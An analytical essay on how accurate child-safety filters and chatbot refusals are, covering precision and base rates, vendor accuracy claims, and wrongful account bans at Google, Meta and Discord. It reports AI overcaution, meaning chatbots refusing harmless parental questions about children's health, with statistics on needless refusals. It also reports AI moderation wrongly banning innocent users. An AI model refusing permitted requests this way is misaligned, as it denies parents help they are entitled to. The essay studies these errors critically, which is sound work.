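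*HateDay* also found that Perspective, Google's moderation tool, often did best on real posts, although academic filters had scored higher on the usual test sets. Those test sets were therefore misleading even about which filter to choose.

Hate-speech filters and child-safety filters address different problems, and public tweets differ from private questions to a chatbot. But both kinds of filter have to judge short texts in which sensitive words are often innocent, so there is no obvious reason to expect child-safety filters to keep their laboratory accuracy in real use.

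### Obvious and disguised abuse

The filter's overall detection rate, S, is also a weighted average. Some people who send abusive requests say exactly what they want, while others use coded language or pose as a worried parent. If v_j is the share of abusive requests of kind j and S_j is the detection rate for that kind, then S = Σ v_j S_j.

Suppose the abusive requests in the invented test set were all blatant, and the filter caught 90% of them. Suppose also that half of the 100 abusive requests in real traffic are disguised, and the filter catches only 50% of those. It then catches 45 blatant requests and 25 disguised ones, 70 in all. Misses triple from 10 to 30, but precision falls only from 1.5% to 1.2%, so a service that monitored only precision would hardly notice the extra misses.

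Studies of trained police officers have treated accuracy under test conditions as evidence of accuracy in real use. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes a laboratory experiment in which trained officers tried to tell who had taken drugs. For every drug tested at different doses, they were worse at spotting people who had taken the lower dose. The headline accuracy figures came from doses three and six times the usual prescription. Two other studies included only drivers already arrested for driving under the influence of drugs.

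*A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found that flaws in study design and differences between patients generally affected sensitivity more than specificity. In medicine, then, laboratory accuracy may carry over less well for detecting true cases than for avoiding false alarms.

LlavaGuard's results suggest that image filters are vulnerable as well. In the KidsNanny study, it detected 83% of all unsafe pictures, but only 14 of the 25 (56%) in which the danger was mainly in the text. KidsNanny, which has a separate tool for reading text, detected all 25. KidsNanny's developers chose the sample, which is very small, but a service where abusers hide messages in pictures would be unwise to rely on the 83% figure.

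If a filter is tested on blatant cases but misses disguised abuse, its test overstates how much abuse it stops, which weakens the argument for tolerating its false alarms. Developers who collect abusive examples from past flags are especially likely to make this error, because those examples include only abuse that some filter could catch.

### What hard test sets are for

Developers can reasonably reply that hard test sets are meant to find faults, not to predict how many users a filter will stop, so the sets don't need to match real use. Panchal and colleagues based their main comparison on *UnsafeBench* because the pictures without people showed no clear difference between the filters.

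A hard test can also set an upper limit on the overall false-alarm rate, because that rate is a weighted average and can't be higher than the rate on the hardest kind of request. If a filter wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 of the most difficult family requests, the developer could be confident that the rate on ordinary traffic was at least that low, without knowing the mix of requests. A 33% rate on the hardest requests would only show that the overall rate is at most 33%, which is too high a limit to be reassuring.

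On this reasoning, Anthropic's refusal rates are fairly reassuring about its chatbots. In its tests, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 0.17% of harmless but sensitive child-related prompts on claude.ai. If the invented text filter did as well on family requests, it would raise about 1,070 false alarms instead of 5,895, and its precision would be 7.8%, close to the original estimate. The 5% in the example is an assumption, and the effect of spectrum on a well-trained model could be small. But a separate classifier that checks messages one at a time may do much worse than the chatbot.

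Hard tests are less reliable for choosing between filters. Suppose a rival to the invented filter wrongly flags fewer family requests (2% instead of 5%) but more plainly harmless ones (1% instead of 0.1%). It would score better on a test made only of family requests. In the invented traffic, it would raise 9,000 false alarms on plainly harmless requests and 1,998 on family requests, nearly twice the invented filter's total. Parents would still be better off, with 1,998 false alarms instead of 4,995. A service can't choose between the two filters from a single score, because it has to decide whether it cares more about the total or about the people who are flagged most often.

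A developer can use the result of a hard test in the mixture formula only if the test requests are typical of their kind, as a random sample of parents' questions about children's bodies would be. If the developer instead collected questions that had fooled an earlier filter, the 5% false-alarm rate would probably be too high even for family requests, and the resulting precision estimate of 1.5% would be too low.

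## What published accuracy figures show and leave out

All three arguments about false alarms depend on how often deployed filters make mistakes. Companies have published some figures on this, but few come with everything a reader needs to apply them to another service: what material the filter checked, how much of it was abusive, which threshold the developer chose, who decided what each item really was (the reference standard), and whether the result counts messages, pictures, cases or accounts.

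### One score for a text filter

OpenAI's free moderation model scored 0.872 for "sexual/minors", the category most likely to flag the father's question about his daughter's rash. OpenAI ran the test in September 2024, when it released the model. It restated the score in June 2026, but warns that the results don't cover newer datasets or models.

The 0.872 is the area under the precision-recall curve, not the share of verdicts that were correct. To draw this curve, a tester starts with a threshold so high that the filter flags nothing, then lowers it gradually, plotting precision against the detection rate at each step. If a filter scores every abusive text above every harmless one, its precision stays at 100% until it has caught all the abuse, and the area is 1.

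A filter that assigns scores at random doesn't get a fixed area such as 0.5. At any threshold, it flags the same share of abusive texts as of harmless ones. Call that share t. With prevalence π, its precision is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)t) = π.

If a model scored texts at random, its precision would equal the prevalence of abusive texts at every threshold, and so would the area under its precision-recall curve. That area would be about 0.5 on a test set where half the texts are abusive, but only about 0.05 where 1 text in 20 is. A score of 0.872 is much more impressive in the second case. OpenAI doesn't say what share of its test texts belonged to each category, so readers can't tell how far above chance the model was.

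For the same reason, readers can't use these scores to compare categories. The model scored 0.950 for general sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Its score for sexual content about minors may be lower than its score for general sexual content because it is worse at recognising such content, or because the test set contained fewer examples of it.

Even a reader who knew the prevalence couldn't work out the false-alarm rate from the area under the precision-recall curve, because very different filters can have the same area. In an invented example, two filters each have an area of about 0.872 on a test set of 1,000 abusive and 1,000 harmless texts. Filter A ranks 76% of the abusive texts above every harmless one and the other 24% below every harmless one. Its precision is 100% for the first 76% of abusive texts and averages about 47% for the rest, so its area is 0.76 + 0.24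 × 0.47, or about 0.872. Filter B has a precision of 87.2% at every threshold until it has caught all the abusive texts.

| Invented filters with the same area | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts flagged when the filter catches 76% of abuse | 0% | 11% |
| Harmless texts flagged when the filter catches all abuse | 100% | 15% |

Suppose a service sets each filter to catch 76% of abuse, and 1 request in 10,000 is abusive. If the rates hold, Filter A raises no false alarms, while only about 0.07% of Filter B's flags are correct. A real filter would probably fall between these extremes. Developers who rely on OpenAI's yes-or-no flag are using one point on the model's curve, and they can't tell from the document which point it is.

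OpenAI says it trains and tests the model on both public data and "production" data from its own services, but the published score comes from a test set with only public samples. The company may therefore have better evidence about real requests than it has released.

The model could be more accurate in use than its score suggests, although its training is only indirect evidence of this. OpenAI trained it partly on real-world data with identifying details removed, and used active learning, in which developers choose the examples that would most improve the model and have people label them. Those are often examples for which the model's classification is uncertain, which could well include parents' questions about children's bodies.

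OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced better accuracy, especially in languages other than English. The later document mentions improvement across forty languages but gives no scores for individual languages, so a mother writing in Turkish can't tell from it whether the filter handles her questions as well as it would in English.

### OpenAI's image classifier

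The evidence on pictures is better. OpenAI (2026) published its *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* on 16 November, the day it released the classifier. A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it performs badly. ROOST calls OpenAI's the first for any CSAM classifier.

The card reports an offline evaluation and an online one. Offline tests use labelled images that the developer has kept out of training, while online tests use material from a running service. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, a partnership with NCMEC let OpenAI train and test the classifier on data from past cases, under access controls. This is a considerable strength, because few developers can test on real abuse material. But past cases involve only abuse that somebody found and reported, and images that nobody has found might be harder to detect.

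ROOST reports that the card explains why precision on such a collection can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. The hypothetical text filter showed this difference when its precision fell from 99.9% to 8.3%.

The online result that received the most attention was an estimate of 48% fewer flags than OpenAI's existing tool, while finding about the same number of abusive pictures. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) says the pictures came from ChatGPT and that other services may get different results. As calculated earlier, the estimate implies that precision rose by a factor of about 1.9, but it doesn't show what the precision was before or after.

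The estimate does, however, limit how many of the existing tool's flags can have been correct. For every 100 pictures that tool flagged, the new one flags 52, and those 52 must include about as many abusive pictures as the original 100 did. So at most about 52 of the original 100 were abusive, and at least about 48 were false alarms. The table shows what the estimate would mean at different starting points.

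| Precision of the existing tool (assumed) | Precision of the new classifier | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 10% | 19% | 53% |
| 30% | 58% | 69% |
| 45% | 87% | 87% |
| 52% | 100% | 100% |

In live use, about half or more of the older tool's flags were wrong, which supports the argument from rarity, at least for that tool. Human reviewers matter a lot when so many flags are wrong. OpenAI's threshold wasn't necessarily a bad choice, though, because a low threshold can be reasonable when people review every flag.

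Readers can't calculate either tool's detection rate from the statement that both caught "about the same number" of abusive pictures. OpenAI has said that its human experts review a case after a classifier flags it, so a picture that both tools missed would not reach them this way. If users uploaded 1,000 abusive pictures and each tool caught the same 500, the comparison would look the same as if users had uploaded only 500 and the tools had caught them all. When people mostly check flagged items, they don't see most of the misses, and researchers call the resulting error verification bias.

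### Why the partners' figures can't be compared

The results from the three companies that tried the classifier before its release measure different things.

| Company | Result | Share of what | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| fal | 72% | High-confidence flags | Reviewers confirmed new CSAM |
| invideo AI | 1 in 4 | Flagged cases | The case led to a ban |
| SafetyKit | 90% | Cases of drawings or animations that sexualise children | The classifier detected the case |

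The figures from fal and invideo AI measure different things, so they don't show that the classifier works much better at fal. fal's figure covers only high-confidence flags, which are more likely to be correct than flags in general. Its reviewers were also counting new CSAM, so the other 28% of flags could include known material as well as harmless pictures. At invideo AI, a case might contain several pictures, and the company might have had good reasons not to ban someone whose picture was abusive, for example if it lacked evidence that the account's owner had uploaded it.

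Even if both figures were precisions at the same threshold, they wouldn't show that the classifier behaved differently at the two services. The odds that a flag is correct are 72 to 28 at fal, about 7.7 times the odds of 1 to 3 at invideo AI. The same error rates would produce both results if abusive pictures were about 7.7 times as common at fal. A difference of that size between services would be ordinary. The rate of sexualised images of children in the sample of Grok's output was well over 1,000 times the rate of CSAM that Microsoft reported.

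None of the three figures shows how many harmless customers the classifier flagged. Suppose one service checks 10,000 pictures and another checks 10 million, and each gets 100 flags, of which 72 are correct. Both would report a precision of 72%, but the first would have a false-alarm rate of about 0.28% and the second about 0.00028%. That difference would matter to a parent deciding whether to upload a photo of a rash.

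SafetyKit's 90% is a detection rate, so it depends on how the company found its test cases. If another filter had already caught most of them, the test would have left out the drawings that are hardest for filters to detect.

### Whose abuse the classifier misses

In OpenAI's test, the classifier detected 61.3% of abusive pictures tagged as showing Black children and at least 84.5% of those for every other racial group reported. The gap looks larger in the miss rates, which were 38.7% for pictures tagged as showing Black children and between 9.7% and 15.5% for the other groups. The classifier was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss an abusive picture if it was tagged as showing a Black child.

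Chance is an unlikely explanation unless the group was very small. Even with only 100 pictures, sampling error would give a range of roughly 52% to 71%, still well below the other groups. Possible causes include differences in the pictures' lighting, quality or type of abuse, or too few Black children in the training data. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance, and that OpenAI depends on data that others supply. They expect a classifier trained on different material, such as Britain's Child Abuse Imagery Database, to perform differently.

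An average could easily hide such a gap from a buyer. If pictures tagged as showing Black children made up 10% of the abusive pictures in a test, and the classifier caught 87% of the rest, the overall detection rate would be 84%. Rodriguez and colleagues say that researchers have found racial disparities for years in both text moderation and image filtering, so other child-safety classifiers probably have them too. But no other developer has published a card that would let anyone check this.

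ROOST adds that the card reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children and says that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. A service might respond to either weakness by lowering its threshold for all pictures. That would catch more abuse, but it would also flag more harmless pictures, and babies and toddlers appear in many of the family photos most likely to be mistaken for abuse. Better training data could help the classifier catch more abuse without flagging more harmless pictures.

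### Scores and claims from vendors

François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM. Companies that publicly disclose using an outside tool of this kind nearly always name Thorn's Safer or Google's Content Safety API. An accurate description of these two products would therefore matter a great deal to customers.

Thorn states that its image classifier can run at 99% precision. The statement leaves out how much abuse the classifier catches at that setting and how common abuse was in the material it checked.

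In 2025, OpenAI said that it used Thorn's classifier to look for new CSAM in uploads. Newsroom America doesn't name the existing tool in the comparison, so the limit of about 52% may not apply to Thorn's classifier. Even if it does, that limit and Thorn's 99% could both be right, because OpenAI may have set the classifier to miss as little as possible, which would lower its precision.

According to OpenAI's developer guide, Thorn's Safer also offers signals of possible exploitation in text, but a buyer can't use a precision figure for pictures to predict whether a message about nappy rash would trigger them.

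A classifier's confidence scores can also look like accuracy figures. In the classifier that Hive offers with Thorn, the scores for all classes, such as CSAM and not CSAM, add up to 1, so a CSAM score of 0.9 looks like a 90% chance that the picture is abusive.

Suppose a filter's scores were exact probabilities of abuse on a collection in which half the pictures were abusive. A score of 0.9 would then mean odds of 9 to 1 that a picture was abusive. On a service where 1 picture in 10,000 is abusive, the same score would mean odds of 9 to 9,999, or a chance of about 0.09%, if the abusive and innocent pictures each resembled those in the collection. A picture would need a score of 0.9999 to have an even chance of being abusive. A moderator who read 0.9 as near certainty could ban many innocent families.

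### Measuring refusals

Chatbots don't return a score when they refuse, so developers test them by counting refusals. *MinorBench*, the 2025 test of assistants for children, reported results only for requests that a model should refuse.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers an earlier image generator, shows why both rows matter. A system card is a model card for a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. OpenAI tested its image filters alone and then with the chatbot's refusals added.

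| Image generator, all kinds of harm | Filters alone | With the chatbot's refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Results that were unsafe | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 10.1% | 17.0% |

Unsafe results fell by about a fifth, while needless refusals rose by about two-thirds. A test that measured only safety would have shown a clear improvement. If OpenAI had used 1,000 prompts for each measure, the extra layer would have prevented 6 unsafe results and refused 69 more harmless requests. That is 11 or 12 needless refusals for each unsafe result prevented, which might be worthwhile if all the unsafe results were sexualised pictures of children. But the test covered every kind of harm, and ordinary use would involve far more harmless requests for each harmful one than the test did.

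These percentages also likely overstate how often the generator refused ordinary customers, since developers tend to choose difficult prompts for such tests. In its later system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model from December 2025, OpenAI describes its "Production Benchmarks" as conversations representative of challenging examples from real use. It adds that it does not think these tests reflect the real-world risk of a coding model.

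Some safety documentation describes a safeguard without reporting how often it goes wrong. According to the card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI uses classifiers to help prevent harmful content, including sexual content involving a minor. A parent whose drawing of children at a paddling pool was blocked could not tell from this whether the block was unusual.

Anthropic's refusal rates of 0.17% to 1.35% on claude.ai are the closest figures to a false-alarm rate for family requests. Interpreting them also requires results on abusive prompts, because a chatbot that answered everything would have a perfect refusal rate of 0%.

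Defenders of filters could cite Anthropic's rates as some evidence that a good chatbot rarely has to choose between protecting children and helping their parents. Many services put a separate text classifier in front of the chatbot. The best-known figure for these classifiers is OpenAI's 0.872, which is not enough to calculate a false-alarm rate.

### Why companies publish so little

In April 2026, François and colleagues called on developers to publish model cards for child-safety tools. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, helped propose model cards in 2019, and they have since become normal elsewhere in AI. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosts more than two million, most with some documentation. François and colleagues attribute this partly to competition. A developer choosing among hundreds of similar models can ignore those without test results, but a company that needs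 a CSAM classifier has only a few to choose from, and switching is expensive.

They argue that secrecy also harms child protection. In their experience, organisations often give up on safety tools because they can't judge how well the tools work, and in the EU a lack of technical information has halted some child-safety programmes. If they are right, people who want more filtering have as much reason to demand accuracy figures as people who want less.

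One objection to publishing weaknesses is that offenders could use them to avoid detection. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that computer security experts long ago concluded that secrecy alone is a poor defence. They recommend several layers of protection, so that beating one filter isn't enough to avoid detection.

This reply is stronger for some kinds of information than for others. A detailed list of pictures that a classifier misses could help an offender, and a company would be right to withhold it. An overall detection rate is much less useful to him. The share of harmless family requests that a filter blocks would be of almost no use, because it measures mistakes that affect other people. Anyone who can use OpenAI's moderation model already gets a score for each text, so keeping the average false-alarm rate secret does little to stop an offender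 from testing his own wording.

Companies can also say that no good benchmark exists. Possessing CSAM is a crime in most places, labelling it requires experts, and the forms of abuse keep changing. François and colleagues accept these difficulties but describe the result as a "tragedy of first movers", in which no company wants to publish imperfect figures while its competitors publish none. They suggest that developers start by reporting whatever tests they have run, along with the limitations, and that trusted bodies eventually run closed test servers. ROOST has made a modest attempt to increase the pressure by having its review software, Coop, display a model card for each outside tool, even if all the fields are empty.

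A third worry is that honest figures would attract criticism or lawsuits. Rodriguez and colleagues answer that hiding a risk doesn't remove it, and that greater openness in other areas of image recognition has led to less racial bias. The worry has some basis. Within eight days of publishing its card, OpenAI faced public criticism over the gap for Black children, while competitors with no published results faced no such comparison. But the same critics praised OpenAI for making the gap visible and called the card a great step forward in their headline.

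François co-wrote both articles and is ROOST's founding president. ROOST worked with OpenAI to offer the new classifier through Coop from its first day, so the praise doesn't come from disinterested observers. If anything, that makes their criticism of the racial gap more credible.

In its card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent testing of CSAM detection, and ROOST has begun research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, on the accuracy of these tools. Both efforts concern abuse material, where testing faces legal obstacles. The false-alarm rate for family requests would be much easier to measure because developers wouldn't need to possess any abusive images. They can legally collect questions about nappy rash, puberty and toilet training, have paediatric nurses and child-protection specialists confirm that the questions are harmless, and count how many the filter blocks.

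## What happens after a false alarm

A false alarm does less harm if somebody corrects it quickly. Defenders of child-safety filters accept many wrong flags partly because they expect reviewers, appeals and the police to clear innocent people. Critics say these checks often fail and a family can lose a great deal in the meantime. Most of the evidence concerns image scanning, since companies publish almost nothing about chatbots refusing parents' typed questions.

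The table lists the main consequences of a flag, roughly from the mildest to the most serious.

| Consequence | What an innocent parent may lose | What can put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Refused answer | Advice, and the time it takes to find it elsewhere | Rephrasing the question |
| Warning, perhaps with a short pause | A conversation and a day's access | Waiting |
| Suspended account | Email, photographs, contacts, sometimes income | An appeal |
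| Report to the authorities | Privacy | Analysts or police who dismiss the report |
| Police inquiry | Reputation, and months of worry | A finding that no crime occurred |

Several of these consequences can happen together, because a company that reports a user for CSAM usually closes the account as well. Which consequence is worst varies from person to person. Someone who runs a business from an account may suffer more from losing it than from a report that the police dismiss without contacting him.

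### How much a reviewer helps

The invented filter flags 5,985 of every million requests when its traffic includes family requests, and only 90 of those flags are correct, a precision of 1.5%. Suppose the service sends every flag to a reviewer, who upholds 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones. About 86 abusive requests and 118 harmless ones remain flagged, so precision rises to 42%.

The odds rule for filters works for reviewers too. Let R be the share of true alarms that the reviewer upholds, and Q the share of false alarms. Then

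odds after review = odds after the flag × R / Q.

The odds after the flag are 90 to 5,895, or about 0.015, and R/Q is 0.95 / 0.02, or 47.5. Multiplying them gives odds of about 0.73, which is a probability of 42%.

The result depends heavily on Q. Some reviewers make the same mistakes as the filter, for example by treating any mention of a child's genitals as sexual. If such a reviewer upholds 10% of the false alarms, R/Q falls to 9.5 and precision is only 13%.

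| Invented traffic, per million requests | Abusive requests still flagged | Harmless requests still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 90 | 5,895 | 1.5% |
| Reviewer upholds 2% of false alarms | 86 | 118 | 42% |
| Reviewer upholds 10% of false alarms | 86 | 590 | 13% |

Even the worse reviewer clears nine out of ten innocent people and wrongly dismisses only four or five abusive requests. Whether that reviewer's 13% precision is good enough depends on how bad a wrongful report is compared with a miss. If it is a tenth as bad, then under the cost rule a service should report flags that have at least a 9% chance of being correct, and both reviewers meet that standard. If it is a third as bad, the standard is 25%, and only the better reviewer meets it.

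A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each upholds 10% of false alarms. If their errors are independent, they both uphold only 1%, and precision rises to 58%. If the same requests mislead both, precision stays near 13%.

Child Safety in Europe says that a company's reviewer and an NCMEC analyst are "highly unlikely" to misread the same image. That is plausible for slips, such as a tired reviewer pressing the wrong key, but much less plausible for a picture that looks abusive to anyone who doesn't know why a parent took it.

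### Why nobody reviews a refusal

The father who asks about his daughter's rash expects an answer within seconds, and no human reviewer could decide that fast. If a service received a billion requests a day and its filter flagged them at the invented rate, reviewers would face about 6 million flags daily. At one minute each, that would take roughly 12,500 people working eight-hour shifts. The father might also prefer the refusal to having a stranger read his question.

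When the chatbot itself refuses a request, a human reviewer may not see the refusal. OpenAI's experts review only what a classifier has flagged, so they would not see a question that the model declined but no classifier flagged. Outside developers can also skip review, because OpenAI's developer guide lets them block a text without sending it to a person.

This leaves the father to act as his own second stage by rewording the question. If the filter flagged 5% of family requests and its errors were independent, it would block both versions only once in 400 cases. But his second version still mentions a three-year-old and her vulva, so whatever triggered the first flag will probably trigger a second. Rewording could even count against him, because OpenAI's guide suggests adding "friction to repeated misuse", and three versions of a blocked question might look like repeated misuse.

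A clarifying question from the chatbot would work better, because the father's reply would add information the filter lacked. Image reviewers often lack such information too, as two American fathers discovered in 2021.

### The father who photographed his son for a doctor

The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes the best-documented false alarm of this kind. On a Friday night in February 2021, a stay-at-home father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and painful, and he took photographs with his Android phone to track the problem. The newspaper uses only his first name, Mark, because he feared for his reputation. His wife arranged an emergency video consultation for the next morning, and a nurse asked her to send pictures for the doctor to review beforehand. She texted a few close-ups from Mark's phone to her own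 and uploaded them to the clinic's messaging system.

Mark's phone also backed up his photographs to Google automatically. Google's classifier for previously unidentified abuse images, introduced in 2018, flagged them. Under Google's procedure, a human moderator then checks whether flagged pictures meet the American legal definition of CSAM. The moderator upheld the flag, and Google disabled Mark's account for "harmful content" two days after he took the pictures.

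He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, including those of his son's first years. His phone contract was with Google as well, so he lost his number. Without the number or the email address, he couldn't receive the security codes for his other accounts. He filled in an appeal form and explained the infection. A few days later, Google refused to restore the account and gave no further reason.

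Google had also reported Mark to NCMEC. Within a week after he took the photographs, the San Francisco police had obtained warrants for everything in his Google account, including his searches, location history, messages and pictures. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred" and tried to tell Mark, but his phone number and email address no longer worked because Google had closed his account. Mark learned of the inquiry only when a letter arrived in December. He appealed to Google again with the police report, and Google refused again.

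A father in Houston, named only as Cassio, had almost the same experience that weekend. A paediatrician had asked for photographs of his son's infection, and Cassio's phone backed them up to Google. Google disabled his email account while he was buying a house, and his mortgage broker became suspicious when he asked to use a different address. A detective later called him to the station and quickly cleared him after seeing his messages to the paediatrician, but he never got his account back either.

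Google stood by both decisions. Its head of child safety operations, Claire Lilley, said the company had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers could recognise medical conditions, but the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's pictures. She added that a later search of his account had found a six-month-old video of a young child lying in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it probably showed his wife and son one morning. According to EFF, an American digital-rights group, Google employees had looked through all his photographs of family and friends.

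The reporter saw the flagged pictures and thought the flag was understandable, because they were explicit close-ups of a child's genitals. The reviewer's mistake was understandable for the same reason. Neither the classifier nor the reviewer had access to the fact that a nurse had asked for the photographs. The police could see the rest of Mark's account, and the Houston detective could read Cassio's messages to the doctor. They corrected the error using this extra information, which a second look at the same pictures would not have provided.

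The video supports Google's decision less than it may seem to. Reviewers who search years of family pictures are likely to find something that looks suspicious out of context, and Google searched only because of the first flag. The police had asked for all of Mark's videos and found no crime.

The two cases show that a false alarm can get past a classifier, a human reviewer and the American tipline, and that a company may keep its penalty in place after the police have cleared the user. Two cases are too few to show how often such errors happen, and Google's tools may have improved since 2021.

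### A 24-hour pause in ChatGPT

The 24-hour pause that OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in November 2026 is much easier to recover from than a closed account. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) says the pause applies to people who ask for material that sexualises children. ChatGPT already blocked such requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes the new measures as a way to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. Child-protection organisations helped design them, and Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania independently evaluated a trial of the warning messages.

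For a wrongly flagged user, losing access for a day is far better than the immediate ban and report to NCMEC that OpenAI described a year earlier. But neither Technopolis News nor Newsroom America explains which requests lead to a pause and which still lead to an immediate ban. OpenAI also removes the flagged conversation, so unless the father kept a copy, he can't show anyone what he wrote.

A pause could do more harm to a child who needs help. If the filter mistook a thirteen-year-old's account of abuse for a request for abusive material, she would lose the chatbot for a day just after confiding in it. She could still reach the specialist support, but a service for people who look for abusive material may not suit her. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance on responding to such disclosures, according to Newsroom America.

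The penalties grow with repeated violations. This works poorly for people whose ordinary questions resemble abusive ones, even though it seems fair to treat a second flag as stronger evidence than a first. Suppose a service used the invented filter, with independent errors, and closed accounts after two flags in 20 requests. Someone asking plainly harmless questions, which have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would have about a 0.02% chance of losing the account. A mother asking about a sick toddler, whose questions have a rate of 5%, would have a 26% chance. OpenAI's warnings should be much rarer, since they are for attempts to find abusive material and not for every question about a child's body.

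Developers who build apps on OpenAI's models have their own reasons to act fast when a user is flagged. If OpenAI sees an app's user trying to generate or upload CSAM, it notifies the developer, who can resolve the problem by banning that user. OpenAI bans developers who don't deal with a persistent pattern. The owner of a small parenting app could lose the business by ignoring a correct notice, but only one customer by acting on a wrong one. OpenAI's developer guide covers permanent bans, trained reviewers and reports to NCMEC, but its checklist doesn't include appeals by people who say they were wrongly flagged.

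### Wrongful bans at Meta and Discord

In 2025, Instagram and Facebook users complained of waves of unjustified bans, and many blamed AI moderation (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*). The complaints continued in 2026. In March, Meta, which owns both services, said it would let AI judge more rule violations and handle more of the appeals (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). Meta later laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done this work. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

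Many of these bans had nothing to do with children. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, lost her accounts for alleged fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta told her she could not request another review.

Athenia Rodney had run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years when hackers took over her accounts and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (a US consumer-protection agency), and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. None of this worked until The New York Times intervened. If the hackers had posted abusive material, the filter may have flagged the content correctly, and Meta's mistake was to blame Rodney for it.

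Meta says its newer AI tools find 10% more violations than human moderators do, with 13% fewer mistakes, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. The 13% covers all of Meta's rules and doesn't separate false alarms from misses. Total mistakes could also rise if AI decides more cases. For every 100 mistakes that staff would have made, the new tools would make 87, so handling 15% more cases of the same kind would bring the total back to 100. If similar models make the first decision and judge the appeal, the second model may share the first one's blind spots, as the second reviewer did in the invented example.

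Discord, a chat service popular with video-game players, mistakenly banned around 8,200 accounts after its child-safety checks went wrong, according to *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026). The service compares uploads with known illegal material, and it matched some harmless pictures of grids, such as chessboards, spreadsheets and the inventory screen in the game Minecraft. One user said Discord had permanently suspended him over alleged child sexual abuse material when he had posted only a Minecraft screenshot.

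*Discord出大包...AI誤判近萬人被封鎖 傳Minecraft截圖也不行* (楊, 2026) reports that Discord acknowledged that similarity matching can produce false alarms. A match was therefore supposed to trigger a second stage, in which the user's uploads were paused until staff had reviewed the picture. Instead, one bug banned the account, and another kept the ban in place even after reviewers had found the picture harmless. The faults began in May 2026, and Discord banned about 200 more people over a weekend in early July before restoring every affected account.

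The reviewers' accuracy didn't help these users, because the correct decisions never reached their accounts. The two-stage calculation assumes that a service acts on its reviewers' decisions, so it would have badly underestimated the harm. Calculating a false-alarm rate from Discord's total would also require knowing how many harmless pictures Discord checked.

An innocent person can be punished even after a correct flag, which the outcome table counts as a successful detection. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained CSAM. Google suspended his accounts. Russo reported the dataset to a child-safety organisation, which led to its removal, but he couldn't get into his accounts for months.

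### Why successful appeals undercount errors

Some companies measure their errors by counting the decisions they reverse on appeal. A wrongful ban appears in that count only if the user appeals and the company then agrees:

errors counted = errors made × share appealed × share of those appeals that succeed.

Suppose a company wrongly bans 1,000 people, 20% of them appeal, and half of those appeals succeed. If the company counted only successful appeals as errors, it would record 100 and miss the other 900. Meta reversed 0.12% of its CSAM decisions after appeals in 2024. If the hypothetical appeal and success rates applied to Meta, its real error rate would be about 1.2%. Nobody outside the company can say whether the true rates are higher or lower.

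Few users are likely to appeal. Mark was afraid to give a newspaper his surname even after the police had cleared him, and others may not want to discuss an accusation of child abuse with anyone. Some users won't know they can appeal, or will find it easier to open a new account. Cassio's case became widely known only because a reporter came across his online post while working on Mark's story.

Appeals can also fail when the user is innocent. Google rejected both of Mark's appeals, so a count of successful appeals would omit the harm done to him. If a company measured its errors this way, rejecting more valid appeals would lower its reported error rate, even though it would be banning just as many innocent people.

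The number of successful appeals can also overstate false alarms, because some guilty users persuade reviewers to restore their access. But this would have to happen very often to offset the innocent users who never appeal. Chatbot refusals normally lead to no successful appeals, since there is usually nothing to appeal.

### What the police can use

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, and 106,353 of them (52%) were relevant under German criminal law, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025), a joint statement by the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner on child sexual abuse. Staff had to read the other 99,375 reports, about 270 a day, without finding evidence of a crime under German law.

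Only some of the 48% of reports that the police set aside were false alarms, because the police can also set a report aside when the filter made no mistake.

| What the police find | Was the filter wrong? |
|---|---|
| A harmless picture, such as children playing on a beach | Yes |
| Material that breaks the company's rules or American law, but not local law | Not by the standard it was applying |
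| Signs of a crime, but with vital images or messages missing | Impossible to tell without them |
| Abusive material that a hacker posted from someone else's account | No, but the account holder is innocent |

American investigators make a similar distinction in Briefly's *Meta's AI sending 'junk' tips to DoJ, US child abuse investigators say*. They complain that Meta sends thousands of tips a month and that many are "just kind of junk". Some of these tips describe nothing criminal. Others suggest a crime, but the pictures, videos or text that an investigator would need are missing or redacted. Better classifiers could reduce the number of tips that describe nothing criminal, but fixing the incomplete ones requires fuller reports. For those, a stricter threshold might only stop some real cases from reaching the police.

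If every criminally relevant German report concerned real abuse, false alarms made up at most 48% of the total. This is strong evidence against the claim that nearly every report to the police is wrong. Company reviewers had already dismissed some of the flags, so the figure doesn't measure how precise the filters were. It is also little evidence about chatbots, since the reports come from many kinds of online service.

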